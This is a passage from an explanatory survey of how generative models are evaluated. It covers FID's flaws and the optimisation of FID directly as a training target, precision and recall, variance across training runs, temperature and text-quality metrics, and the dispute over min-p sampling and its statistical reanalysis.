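With only one number per image, the formula reduces to (mr − mg)² + (sr − sg)², where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation (spread), and r and g stand for real and generated images. Suppose the number measures brightness, and real images have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A generator with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1 makes images that are as varied as real ones but too bright on average. It scores 0.5² = 0.25. A generator with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5 gets the average brightness right but leaves out most of the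 very dark and very bright images. It also scores 0.25. So does a generator with a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.6, which has both faults (0.09 + 0.16). The score alone therefore can't distinguish a wrong average from a lack of variety, although the two faults need different fixes.

Means and spreads also leave out the shape of a distribution. If half of a generator's images had a brightness of −1 and half had a brightness of 1, the mean would be 0 and the spread 1, the same as for the real images, but the generator would never make an image of ordinary brightness. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) lists the Gaussian assumption among FID's main drawbacks. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula is also exact for a wider family of distributions, so showing that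 the embeddings are not Gaussian doesn't prove that the formula is inexact. For the formula to be exact, the two sets must still have the same basic shape, and in the brightness example they don't.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall score each fault separately. The usual version, which Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses nearest neighbours. The embedding of each real image is the centre of a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images, with k often set to 3. Together the balls mark out the region that real images occupy. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball constructed the same way around the generated images.

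Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and seven real images have the embeddings (−3, 0), (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). With k = 1, each real image gets a ball of radius 1. The table compares two generators that make seven images each.

| Generator | First number | Second number | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied but wrong | −3 to 3 in steps of 1 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 0% | 0% |
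| Right but monotonous | −0.6 to 0.6 in steps of 0.2 | 0 | 2.56 | 100% | 14% |

Each of the varied generator's images lies 1.6 from the nearest real image, outside every ball. The monotonous generator's images all lie inside the real region, but its own balls have a radius of only 0.2 and contain one of the seven real images.

*Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.21 for an older model called LDM, compared with 0.82 and 0.72 for MAR-H. Their FIDs were 26.1 and 3.1, which rank MAR-H far ahead but don't show that LDM's weakness was variety.

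Precision and recall measure only whether an image falls inside a region, not how many images fall in each part of it. In a large sample, the generator that was slightly too bright would score close to 100% on both, because its images overlap so much with the real ones. A single odd photograph can also inflate precision, because its neighbours are far away and it gets a very large ball, so poor images that land inside count as realistic. Two later metrics are density, which counts how many generated images fall in the neighbourhoods of real ones, and coverage, which counts how many of those neighbourhoods contain at least one generated image.

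### Checks with known answers

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six such pairs of metrics on artificial data where the right answer is known. One test used two cubes that share a fifth of their volume, in various numbers of dimensions, so both metrics in a pair should be about 0.2. Another made the real and generated data identical in many dimensions and completely different in one. A program checked whether each metric met a fixed criterion.

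Every metric failed many of the 30 criteria. The precision described above met 11 and the recall met 9. Density did best among the fidelity metrics, which measure realism, with 18. No diversity metric met more than 13. None came close to 0.2 on the cubes, and none reliably found the one dimension that was wrong. Most of them sum differences over all dimensions, so the one that differs is hard to detect among those that match. Density should be about 1 when the two sets are the same, but in some high-dimensional tests it rose to about 200 for data that was wrong.

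Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed, and that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They did not test FID, which combines the two properties. Their title goes further than their results in one respect, since every metric passed the basic test of detecting when two bell curves move apart. Critics could also object that some tests use simple shapes, such as cubes, that nobody needs to generate. The researchers reply that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to succeed in complicated ones. This argument is persuasive for the tests on outliers, which real photographs certainly contain, but less so for a test on rounded numbers that they designed for tables of data.

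### How much of the training data a generator covers

Dombrowski and colleagues measure diversity by counting. If a die shows only ten different faces in 1,000 rolls, it probably doesn't have 1,000 sides. They treat each generated image as a roll, and the face it shows is the training image with the nearest embedding. Their Image Retrieval Score is based on how many different training images turn up.

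Even a perfect generator would miss some training images, because drawing N times at random from N images finds only about 63% of them. The researchers therefore estimate how many training images would turn up if the generator ran forever. Real photographs held out from training also retrieve fewer training images than they should, which suggests that the embeddings place different images too close together. To compensate, the researchers divide the generator's score by the score for real photographs.

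The table shows three sizes of one generator, EDM-2, on ImageNet.

| Model | FID | Recall | Image Retrieval Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM-2 XS | 3.79 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| EDM-2 XL | 2.92 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| EDM-2 XXL | 2.87 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

From the smallest model to the largest, FID improves by 0.9 points and recall by 0.06, while the estimated share of the training data the model covers rises from 46% to 75%. No generator in the study exceeded 77%. To check the coverage estimate, the researchers removed classes from a set of real photographs. The estimate fell roughly in step with the number of classes, whereas recall never rose above about 0.8, even with every class present.

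The 77% figure is not a literal share. It depends on which network makes the embeddings, and the researchers' own generator scored 1.51 on a set of faces, meaning that its images retrieved more training photographs than real faces did. The score also rewards copying. A program that output random images from its training set would be the ideal generator by this definition, just as a language model that repeated its example levels could get full marks on the PCG Benchmark.

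### FID and human judgement

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran what was then the largest human study of image generators. They collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 models. Participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. Models that caused more mistakes were ranked as more realistic. They then compared this ranking with 17 automated metrics.

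When computed with Inception-v3, none of the common metrics correlated strongly with people's judgements, except on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny, simple pictures. On three of the four datasets, the images that people most often mistook for real ones came from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. But FID often ranked these models below generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing against a second network trained to detect fakes.

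Stein and colleagues found that the mismatch did not come from realistic models having little variety, which would worsen their FID but not the participants' ratings of realism. One GAN, GigaGAN, was further from the training data in diversity than most of the diffusion models but had a better FID. They attribute the mismatch to the Inception network. When they mapped which parts of a portrait influenced FID most, these were typically outside the face, because Inception-v3 learned to recognise ImageNet's classes of object.

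Keeping the Fréchet formula but replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, removed most of the disagreement. So the study is much stronger evidence against the embedding than against the formula. The models it tested are now old, but the same objection appears in work from 2026.

People also want more from generated images than realism. Wu and colleagues studied images of the retina, which hospitals might use to train programs that detect eye disease. One of their datasets had 78,537 photographs without signs of glaucoma needing referral and only 2,616 with them, so they generated 75,921 more of the rare kind. They then compared seven metrics, including FID, with how much the extra images improved the trained programs.

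The seven metrics mostly agreed with one another, with Kendall's τ above 0.7 in 78% of pairwise comparisons. But their rankings did not match the rankings by actual benefit, even though one of the metrics used a network trained on retinal images. Agreement among several distance metrics is therefore weak evidence that a generator is useful, since the metrics may share the same flaw.

### How large a difference counts

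FID is also hard to measure reliably. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes an artificial example, with exactly Gaussian data, in which estimates from 50,000 images consistently rank two generators in the wrong order. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing how images were resized, or saving them as JPEG files, shifted FID by as much as some claimed breakthroughs did.

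A number called the seed determines the many random choices made in training a generator. Dufour and colleagues trained the same model 25 times, changing only the seed, and generated ten sets of images with each trained model. The 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining the model gave a standard deviation of 0.438, about 3.2 times the 0.137 from resampling images from one trained model.

This matters because researchers usually train a model once. If they report an error bar, they get it by drawing new images from the same model, which captures only the smaller source of variation. Three random parts of training contribute to the larger source, the variation between training runs. Varying only the noise added at each training step reproduces 77% of the spread, varying only the model's random starting point reproduces 67%, and varying only the order of the training images reproduces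 51%. The effects overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

The spread in FID due to retraining stayed at about 1–2% of the average, with a median of 1.3%, across four model sizes and up to two million training steps. In the largest model, the luckiest seed needed half as much training as the unluckiest to reach the same FID, so luck could be mistaken for progress.

Dufour and colleagues recommend treating FID gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient, because 1.3% is one standard deviation for a single trained model. The difference between two models trained from the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so nearly half of such pairs would differ by more than 1.3%. Elsewhere in the paper, they give stricter advice to disregard gaps under 2% and to confirm gains under 3–4% by training with several seeds.

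The figures come from one family of models on ImageNet, and the researchers warn that other generators may have a different floor. Tuning the guidance scale (which controls how strongly a generator follows its prompt or class) for each run cut the spread to 0.67%. It also changed which seeds scored best.

### Using FID as a training target

For most of FID's history, researchers lowered it by trying new designs and keeping those that scored well. Yang and colleagues instead trained generators to lower it directly.

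Training adjusts a network in many small steps, each based on a batch of perhaps 1,024 images. FID needs far more images, since 1,024 embeddings of 2,048 numbers each cannot give a reliable covariance matrix. Tracing how every network setting affects 50,000 images at every step would take too much computation. FD-loss, a method from Yang and colleagues, calculates the distance over a large population of images but works out each adjustment from the current batch alone.

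In one version, the program keeps the embeddings of the most recent 50,000 images in a queue. Each new batch pushes out the oldest embeddings, and the program treats the ones already in the queue as fixed numbers. The other version stores only running averages:

μ ← 0.999 μ + 0.001 μ(batch)

A similar average of squares and products gives the covariance. Images from long ago gradually fade out of both averages.

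Yang and colleagues started from a finished generator with an FID of 3.31. Training it on single batches, without a queue, worsened the FID to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 stored embeddings lowered it to 0.89, and running averages lowered it to 0.81. These gains are much too large to be due to chance. A queue of 500,000 gave a worse FID, 1.22, than the smaller queue because many of its embeddings came from an outdated version of the generator.

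With larger models and more training, FID fell to 0.72. These one-step generators produce an image in a single pass through the network, whereas diffusion models often need dozens or hundreds. FD-loss could also convert a multi-step model into a one-step generator. The multi-step model JiT-L had an FID of 292 when run in one step, and 0.77 after 50 rounds of training with FD-loss.

Real photographs have a worse FID. ImageNet's validation images score 1.68 when compared with its training set. They are a separate sample, so their means and covariances differ slightly from the training set's, while FD-loss pushes a generator towards exactly the training set's values. A lower FID than that of real photographs therefore doesn't make generated images more realistic. When Yang and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of images, their best generator still lost to the real photographs.

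### Goodhart's law and the average over six embeddings

The Dangerous Dave levels that scored as different but looked alike were a small example of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the law's origin. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later extended the idea to any measure that people turn into a target.

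Among generators that weren't trained on FID, a lower FID often goes with better images, because many improvements in realism also bring the images' embeddings closer to those of real photographs. But training on FID favours any change that lowers the score, whether or not it improves the images.

Yang and colleagues tested this by training the same generator with different embeddings. The table shows some of the results. The last column is their proposed replacement for FID, explained below. Lower is better in both columns.

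| Embedding used in training | FID | Average ratio over six embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |

MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP2 by matching images with text. Training with either one worsened FID to about twice its starting value. Yet Yang and colleagues report that the resulting images had better-formed objects than those of the model with an FID of 0.81. They based this on their own inspection of samples. Their study of human preferences covered only models trained with all three embeddings, which people preferred to the starting models.

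The proposed replacement first divides the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of the real validation images, separately for each embedding:

ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

Validation images always score 1. The final score is the average of the ratios for six networks. For the starting model, the ratios were about 2.0 for Inception-v3, 1.9 for ConvNeXt-v2, 10.1 for DINOv2, 13.8 for MAE, 31.0 for SigLIP2 and 23.3 for CLIP, averaging 13.7. In Inception-v3's embedding, the starting model's images were therefore only twice as far from the training images as real photographs were, but in SigLIP2's they were 31 times as far.

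On this scale the best ImageNet generators from other groups scored about 3. The best FD-loss model at the same image size scored 1.89, which is substantially better, but its training had used three of the six embeddings. The average also gives most weight to embeddings with large ratios, and SigLIP2 alone supplied 38% of the starting model's total. Yang and colleagues present the average as a more robust automatic score than FID, not as a substitute for human judgement. They acknowledge that it depends on the choice of networks and keeps the Gaussian assumption.

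### Learned embeddings and separate directions

Gao, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the problem, which they call "Fréchet hacking", more directly in *AdvFD* (August 2026). They left a generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found was plainly visible and made the images worse, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

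Something similar happened during ordinary training with FD-loss. Over 25,000 steps, the ratio for Inception-v3, which the training used, improved by 29.4%, while the ratio for CLIP, which it did not use, worsened by 8.5%. Adding more fixed networks might not solve the problem, because training could then exploit whatever they all miss.

Gao and colleagues add a network that keeps learning. In alternating steps, the generator changes to reduce the distance between its images and real ones, and the added network changes its embedding to make the remaining difference as large as possible. The network could make the distance a hundred times larger just by multiplying all its outputs by ten, which would reveal nothing new. To prevent this, the method rescales the embeddings so that those of real images always have a standard spread.

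The average ratios over three and over six embeddings were 32% to 41% lower than with FD-loss alone on two sizes of generator. This helps with training more than with ranking, because the extra network adapts to each generator and two research groups would therefore be measuring with different networks.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, break FID into parts. They choose a direction in the embedding, such as one from dark images to bright ones, and calculate how much of the total distance lies along it. If the directions are all at right angles, the parts add up to FID exactly.

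Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, as the reference. The model's FID was 14.6, and a single direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of it. With the help of CLIP, they identified the direction as roughly the simplicity of the composition, from cluttered scenes to single objects. The generated images were simpler than COCO's.

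This helps to explain why, when the model took more steps to remove noise, its images scored better on ImageReward, a metric trained on human preferences, but worse on FID. About two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the same direction, as the images drifted further towards single, uncluttered subjects. Raising the guidance scale also improved ImageReward and worsened FID.

The images had moved away from COCO, as FID showed. But it is a mistake to treat distance from COCO as poor quality, since that would also penalize an image that is unusual on purpose. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that the effect depends on the reference set and persists when DINOv2 replaces Inception-v3. Evaluators who change the network, as Stein and colleagues recommended, therefore still need to choose suitable reference images.

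### The case for keeping FID

Despite all this, papers from October and November 2026 still report FID. Dufour and colleagues give one reason, "a decade of comparable numbers". A researcher can compare a new generator's FID with hundreds of published results, which no newer metric allows. Dufour and colleagues present their own findings more as a better way to measure FID, with several training runs and an error bar, than as a verdict on it.

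*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to metrics for medical data, considers FID most suitable for comparing models, but warns that different implementations can give incompatible values. The long record of FID scores is therefore useful only where researchers used the same software, reference images and number of samples.

Many papers now report FID alongside other scores. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) gives FID, precision, recall and the six-embedding average. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) reports FID with tests of how well images match their prompts and scores that predict human preference. *FeaTok* (2026) puts the six-embedding average in the main text and FID in an appendix, out of convention. It uses different generation settings for each, so the two scores are computed on different sets of images from the same model.

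Training on FID makes comparison harder still. Two models may have the same FID for different reasons if only one was trained with FD-loss. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) uses a light version of FD-loss as one of four training goals, and releases models trained with and without it so that other researchers can measure the difference.

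## Sentences from language models: temperature and the quality-diversity curve

Language models have a setting called temperature, similar to an image generator's guidance scale, that makes word choices more predictable or more random. The same model can write cautious, repetitive text at a low temperature and wild text at a high one, so comparing two models at a single temperature can be misleading.

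### How temperature changes a word choice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step its network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, z. The scores become probabilities after division by the temperature, T:

p(word) = exp(z(word)/T) / Σ exp(z/T)

The sum runs over all words in the vocabulary. The program then picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

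Suppose a model has written "Ruth's garden is full of" and only three words can follow. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the program squares them to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.46. At T = 2 it takes square roots instead of squaring, then divides by the new sum.

| Word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| roses | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
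| weeds | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| clocks | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how unpredictable the choice of word is. It is 0 if one word is certain and 1.58 bits if three words are equally likely. As the temperature approaches 0, the program always takes the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding.

The risk of an odd word grows with sentence length. If each word in a twenty-word sentence had the same risk of being an odd choice like "clocks", the sentence would contain no odd words 64% of the time at T = 0.5, 12% at T = 1 and about 1% at T = 2.

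*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of temperature in a small model trained on news. At temperature 0 the model wrote the same sentence about a company's shares every time. At 0.7 its sentences were fluent and varied, and at 1 they were grammatical but often made little sense as a whole. At 2 the grammar broke down, as in "If you go at watch crucial characters putting awareness in Washington".

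### Scores for text

BLEU, a metric from machine translation research, measures how many of a text's n-grams (sequences of n words) also appear in reference texts. If the reference is "the garden is full of roses" and the model writes "the garden is full of clocks", five of the six single words match, as do four of the five pairs, three of the four triples, two of the three four-word sequences and one of the two five-word sequences. BLEU-5 is the geometric mean of these five fractions, here about 0.70. It also penalises outputs shorter than the reference.

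Self-BLEU uses the same calculation to measure diversity. It compares each generated sentence with the other generated sentences, so a high value means the model repeats itself. A simpler measure is the share of distinct n-grams. The two garden sentences together contain ten word pairs, six of them distinct, so the share is 60%.

Perplexity, the usual way of reporting cross-entropy, is the exponential of the average −log p per token, so a model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Lower values mean better prediction. Researchers also use an established model to compute the perplexity of generated text, and treat a low value as a sign of fluency.

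Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE, which uses a language model to turn human and machine texts into embeddings and groups them into clusters. It compares the share of human texts that fall in each cluster with the share of machine texts that do. Clusters with mostly machine text suggest poor quality, and clusters with mostly human text suggest a lack of variety. The score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Like FID, MAUVE combines quality and diversity in one number and depends on the network that makes the embeddings.

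*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model can score well on both BLEU and Self-BLEU even if it picks each word by looking only at the four words before it. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model's BLEU-5 was 20.67, against 20.73 for real news text, and its Self-BLEU-5 was 19.73, against 20.73. By these measures it nearly matched the news text in quality and was slightly more diverse, but its sentences were very poor. Such sentences can still score well because the short word sequences in them can all be plausible even when the whole sentence makes no sense.

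### Adversarial generators and the temperature sweep

A language model ordinarily learns to predict the next word of human text. When it writes, it has to continue from its own earlier words, and many researchers suspected that this made mistakes build up. From 2017, several groups instead trained text generators as GANs, the adversarial method already common for images. They reported better text than ordinary language models produced, but most measured only quality.

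One standard test used artificial data from a fixed network with random settings. Researchers can calculate exactly how probable any sentence is under that network. A model's score is the average negative log probability of its sentences, and lower is better. A plain language model at temperature 1 scored 9.40, an early GAN called SeqGAN scored 8.74, and the best GAN in the comparison scored 6.91. When Caccia and colleagues lowered the plain model's temperature to 0.4, it scored 5.50. At 0.001, where it wrote a single sequence over and over, it scored 4.58.

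"Language GANs Falling Short" proposed a temperature sweep, which generates text at many temperatures and plots quality against diversity. Each model then has a curve instead of a point. If one model has higher quality at every level of diversity, it is the better choice. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much diversity the use requires.

The table gives some of their figures for news sentences, on a scale of 0 to 1.

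| Source of sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Plain model, T = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

LeakGAN scores higher than SeqGAN on quality but lower on diversity. From these four scores we can't tell whether LeakGAN is a better generator or just gives up diversity for quality. A single score is even less informative, because anyone can improve it by changing the temperature, lowering it for quality or raising it for diversity. At T = 0.8 the plain model beats LeakGAN on both scores but trails SeqGAN on diversity. The comparison with SeqGAN was settled only by the temperature sweep, where the plain model's curve was ahead of every GAN's along its whole length, both on these scores and on another pair that used language models as judges.

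The GANs had the advantage in tuning, because Caccia and colleagues tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and a sixth as many of the plain model. They also found that the GAN's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The training made the generators less random, much as a lower temperature would, which explains why the GANs looked better on quality alone.

Their results also cast doubt on BLEU as a measure of quality. When they adjusted the plain model's temperature so that its BLEU scores matched those of real news, the sentences were poor. To get good sentences consistently, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice as high as for real news. The BLEU score of human writing is therefore not a safe target for a generator.

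De Masson d'Autume and colleagues later trained a GAN without first training it as an ordinary language model. It scored about as well as an ordinary model on quality and diversity, but its perplexity on news text was much worse, at 154 against 42.

### The likelihood trap

Lowering the temperature makes text more probable and, down to a point, better. This suggests that the most probable text is the best. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

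The researchers gave the model the first 20 words of an article and had it write the next 30 tokens. They chose 100 of these continuations, ranging from very improbable to very probable, and 146 crowdworkers (an appendix gives 136) rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The workers had passed a qualifying test, which most applicants failed. The researchers then averaged the ratings over groups of five continuations with similar probabilities.

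Ratings rose with log probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a drop that Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. For 30 tokens, a log probability of −58.09 is an average probability of about 14% per token. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a continuation with a log probability of −74 read like ordinary sports reporting, and one with −14 repeated the prompt. A continuation of a different prompt, with a log probability of −229, was gibberish.

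The curve is based on 100 short texts from one old model, so the exact turning point is unlikely to apply elsewhere. The pattern is better supported, because translation researchers had already found that searching harder for the most probable sentence eventually makes translations worse. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary random samples fell beyond the turning point, so the trap mainly affects methods that search for the most probable text.

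Zhang and colleagues tried to exploit the curve by discarding every continuation beyond the turning point and favouring the more probable ones among the rest. Raters liked the results less than those of any other method at the same diversity. One likely reason is that the cutoff was the same for every prompt. It removed almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others, leaving the worse ones.

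The other methods in the comparison were temperature and two ways of removing unlikely words before each choice. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable words whose probabilities total at least p. The researchers collected over 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 continuations across 48 prompts and 20 settings, and compared the methods at equal entropy.

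The methods were about equally good when diversity was high. When diversity was low, top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Agreement between raters was low (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so a study with few ratings could easily have produced a different order.

### Min-p and the claim to improve both

Min-p sampling also removes unlikely words, but its cutoff moves with the model's confidence. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define it by a base threshold, usually 0.05 or 0.1. A word stays in the running if

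p(word) ≥ base × p(most probable word)

The min-p paper gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% as the next word. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4%, and words such as "water" and "moisture" become more likely. Top-p keeps many of these words, which leaves "light" with a 38% chance. Min-p with a base of 0.1 sets the cutoff at a tenth of the top word's probability, or 3.44%. Only "light" and "sunlight" remain, at 81% and 19%. When a story could continue in many ways, the top word has a low probability, so the cutoff is lower and many words remain.

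Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves quality and diversity together, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and the organisers selected it for a talk.

Part of the evidence came from human readers. The researchers had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, write stories at three temperatures, once with settings meant to give low diversity and once with settings meant to give high diversity. For each setting, 54 participants read the same three stories and rated their quality and diversity from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings for the high-diversity settings. "Basic" means sampling with temperature alone. It has no diversity setting, so participants in effect rated it twice at each temperature, and the third column gives its ratings from the low-diversity half.

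| Temperature | Rating | Basic (low half) | Basic (high half) | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 7.55 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| 1 | Diversity | 7.08 | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | Quality | 7.76 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| 2 | Diversity | 7.66 | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | Quality | 6.75 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| 3 | Diversity | 7.04 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

Min-p has the highest average in every row, but most of its leads are small. Basic sampling's own averages differed by as much as 0.58 between the two halves, and only one of min-p's six leads over basic sampling in the high half is larger than that (0.74, for quality at temperature 3).

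### The reanalysis

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the published ratings. The version of the min-p paper that reviewers read compared min-p only with top-p. It left out the ratings of basic sampling, which made up a third of all the scores in the data.

They ran 12 tests on the high-diversity ratings, comparing min-p with each of the other two methods on quality and diversity at all three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better at the 5% level in five of the 12. Because running many tests makes a lucky result more likely, the standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. After that correction, only one result remained significant, again quality at temperature 3 compared with basic sampling.

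Nguyen and colleagues based their conclusion on a single test that pooled all the settings, including top-p with p = 0.1, which removes nearly every word but the most probable one. Participants gave stories generated with that setting diversity ratings of only about 2, which lowered top-p's average. In written comments, more participants preferred basic sampling than preferred min-p.

Every participant read the same three stories per setting, so no test on these ratings can show how people would rate another three from the same sampler. Adding participants would only give a more precise estimate of how people rate the original three. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that each diversity score describes one set of three stories.

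They also had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare creative writing produced with different sampling settings against writing produced with basic sampling at temperature 1. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of comparisons. With a different random seed, the same setting won 52.9%, and the margin of error was about 3.7 points either way. Schaeffer and colleagues count roughly twice as many min-p settings as top-p settings in this test, and ten times as many as for basic sampling, so min-p had more chances at a high score.

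### Two questions about the same sampler

Nguyen and colleagues also tested accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved.

| Temperature | Basic | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| 0.7 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 48.4 | 67.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.2 |
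| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

At temperatures of 1.5 and 2, min-p solves far more problems than the other methods, but fewer than any of the three methods solves at 0.7, so these figures give no reason to raise the temperature. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing methods at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature and keep it.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared the best score each method could reach with the same amount of tuning. They tested nine models, each before and after instruction training, with 31 temperatures and up to six settings per method. This took about 6,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For a given number of settings, they drew that many at random for each method, kept the best score, and averaged the results over 150 repetitions. The methods scored nearly the same. When the researchers repeated the tests with a different prompt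 format that Nguyen and colleagues suggested, min-p did better on two models.

This sweep measured only accuracy, so it doesn't address one of the original paper's more relevant results. On GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues had plotted accuracy against diversity for 20 settings each of min-p and top-p, counting diversity only among correct solutions to avoid rewarding nonsense. Min-p's curve was ahead, but the plot covers one small model, Mistral 7B, and varied solutions to arithmetic problems are not the same as varied stories. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original, that min-p makes high temperatures less damaging. Nobody has shown that it gives better and more varied stories than a well-tuned alternative.

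### The reply to the critics

After meeting their critics, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings to their paper and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, because the search behind it had returned many false matches. They also ran a second study with new participants, complete stories and different settings.

They ran the new study mainly because the software in the first one had applied temperature after removing unlikely words, which weakened the effect of removing them. This is a fair explanation for small differences between the methods, but it also means that the first study was poor evidence for min-p.

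Min-p's developers read the second study as reinforcing their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree, because min-p led only in settings where all the methods, including min-p, scored lower than in other settings. They acknowledge that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures and that new evidence could change their conclusions.

In a blog post with the same title as the critique, Schaeffer (2025) says that the min-p researchers' public comment acknowledging some of the changes was misleading and incomplete. In April 2026, Schaeffer (2026) wrote that the min-p paper's central claims were still unchanged, and that the conference's programme chairs had responded by suggesting a comment on the paper's review page.

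Other researchers have since proposed alternatives to min-p. *Control the Temperature* (2025) describes a method that switches between greedy decoding and high-temperature sampling as it writes. It compares methods by the area under the quality-diversity curve, a measure Caccia and colleagues had suggested, and reports more accurate output than min-p at high temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a cutoff that provably does not depend on temperature.

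### Temperature after preference training

Developers now train most chat models by rewarding the answers people prefer, which tends to concentrate probability on a few favoured answers. Temperature still strongly affects whether these models' output makes sense. With basic sampling, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one such model, fell from 85% at temperature 0 to 10% at 1.5.

Temperature's effect on useful variety looks much weaker. In the first min-p study, participants' diversity ratings for stories from basic sampling in the high-diversity half fell slightly, from 7.66 at temperature 1 to 7.57 at 2 and 7.43 at 3, although three stories per setting is weak evidence.

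The rainbow example suggests a reason. The model gives "light" a probability of 98%, so raising the temperature slightly changes little. Raising it to 3 takes 64 percentage points away from "light", but the next most likely word, "sunlight", gains only about 7 of them. The rest goes to many words that were very improbable at first, most of them wrong. Temperature redistributes probability using only the model's existing scores, so it cannot favour a good word over a bad one with the same score.

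Changing the prompt can do more for diversity than changing the temperature. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors, mostly at temperature 1. Answers by the same model to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. Rewording the prompt, for instance by telling the model to write as a poet known for startling images, made the embeddings more varied at the same temperature. They did not test whether the metaphors stayed as good.

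## Images from prompts: GenEval and the cost of obedience

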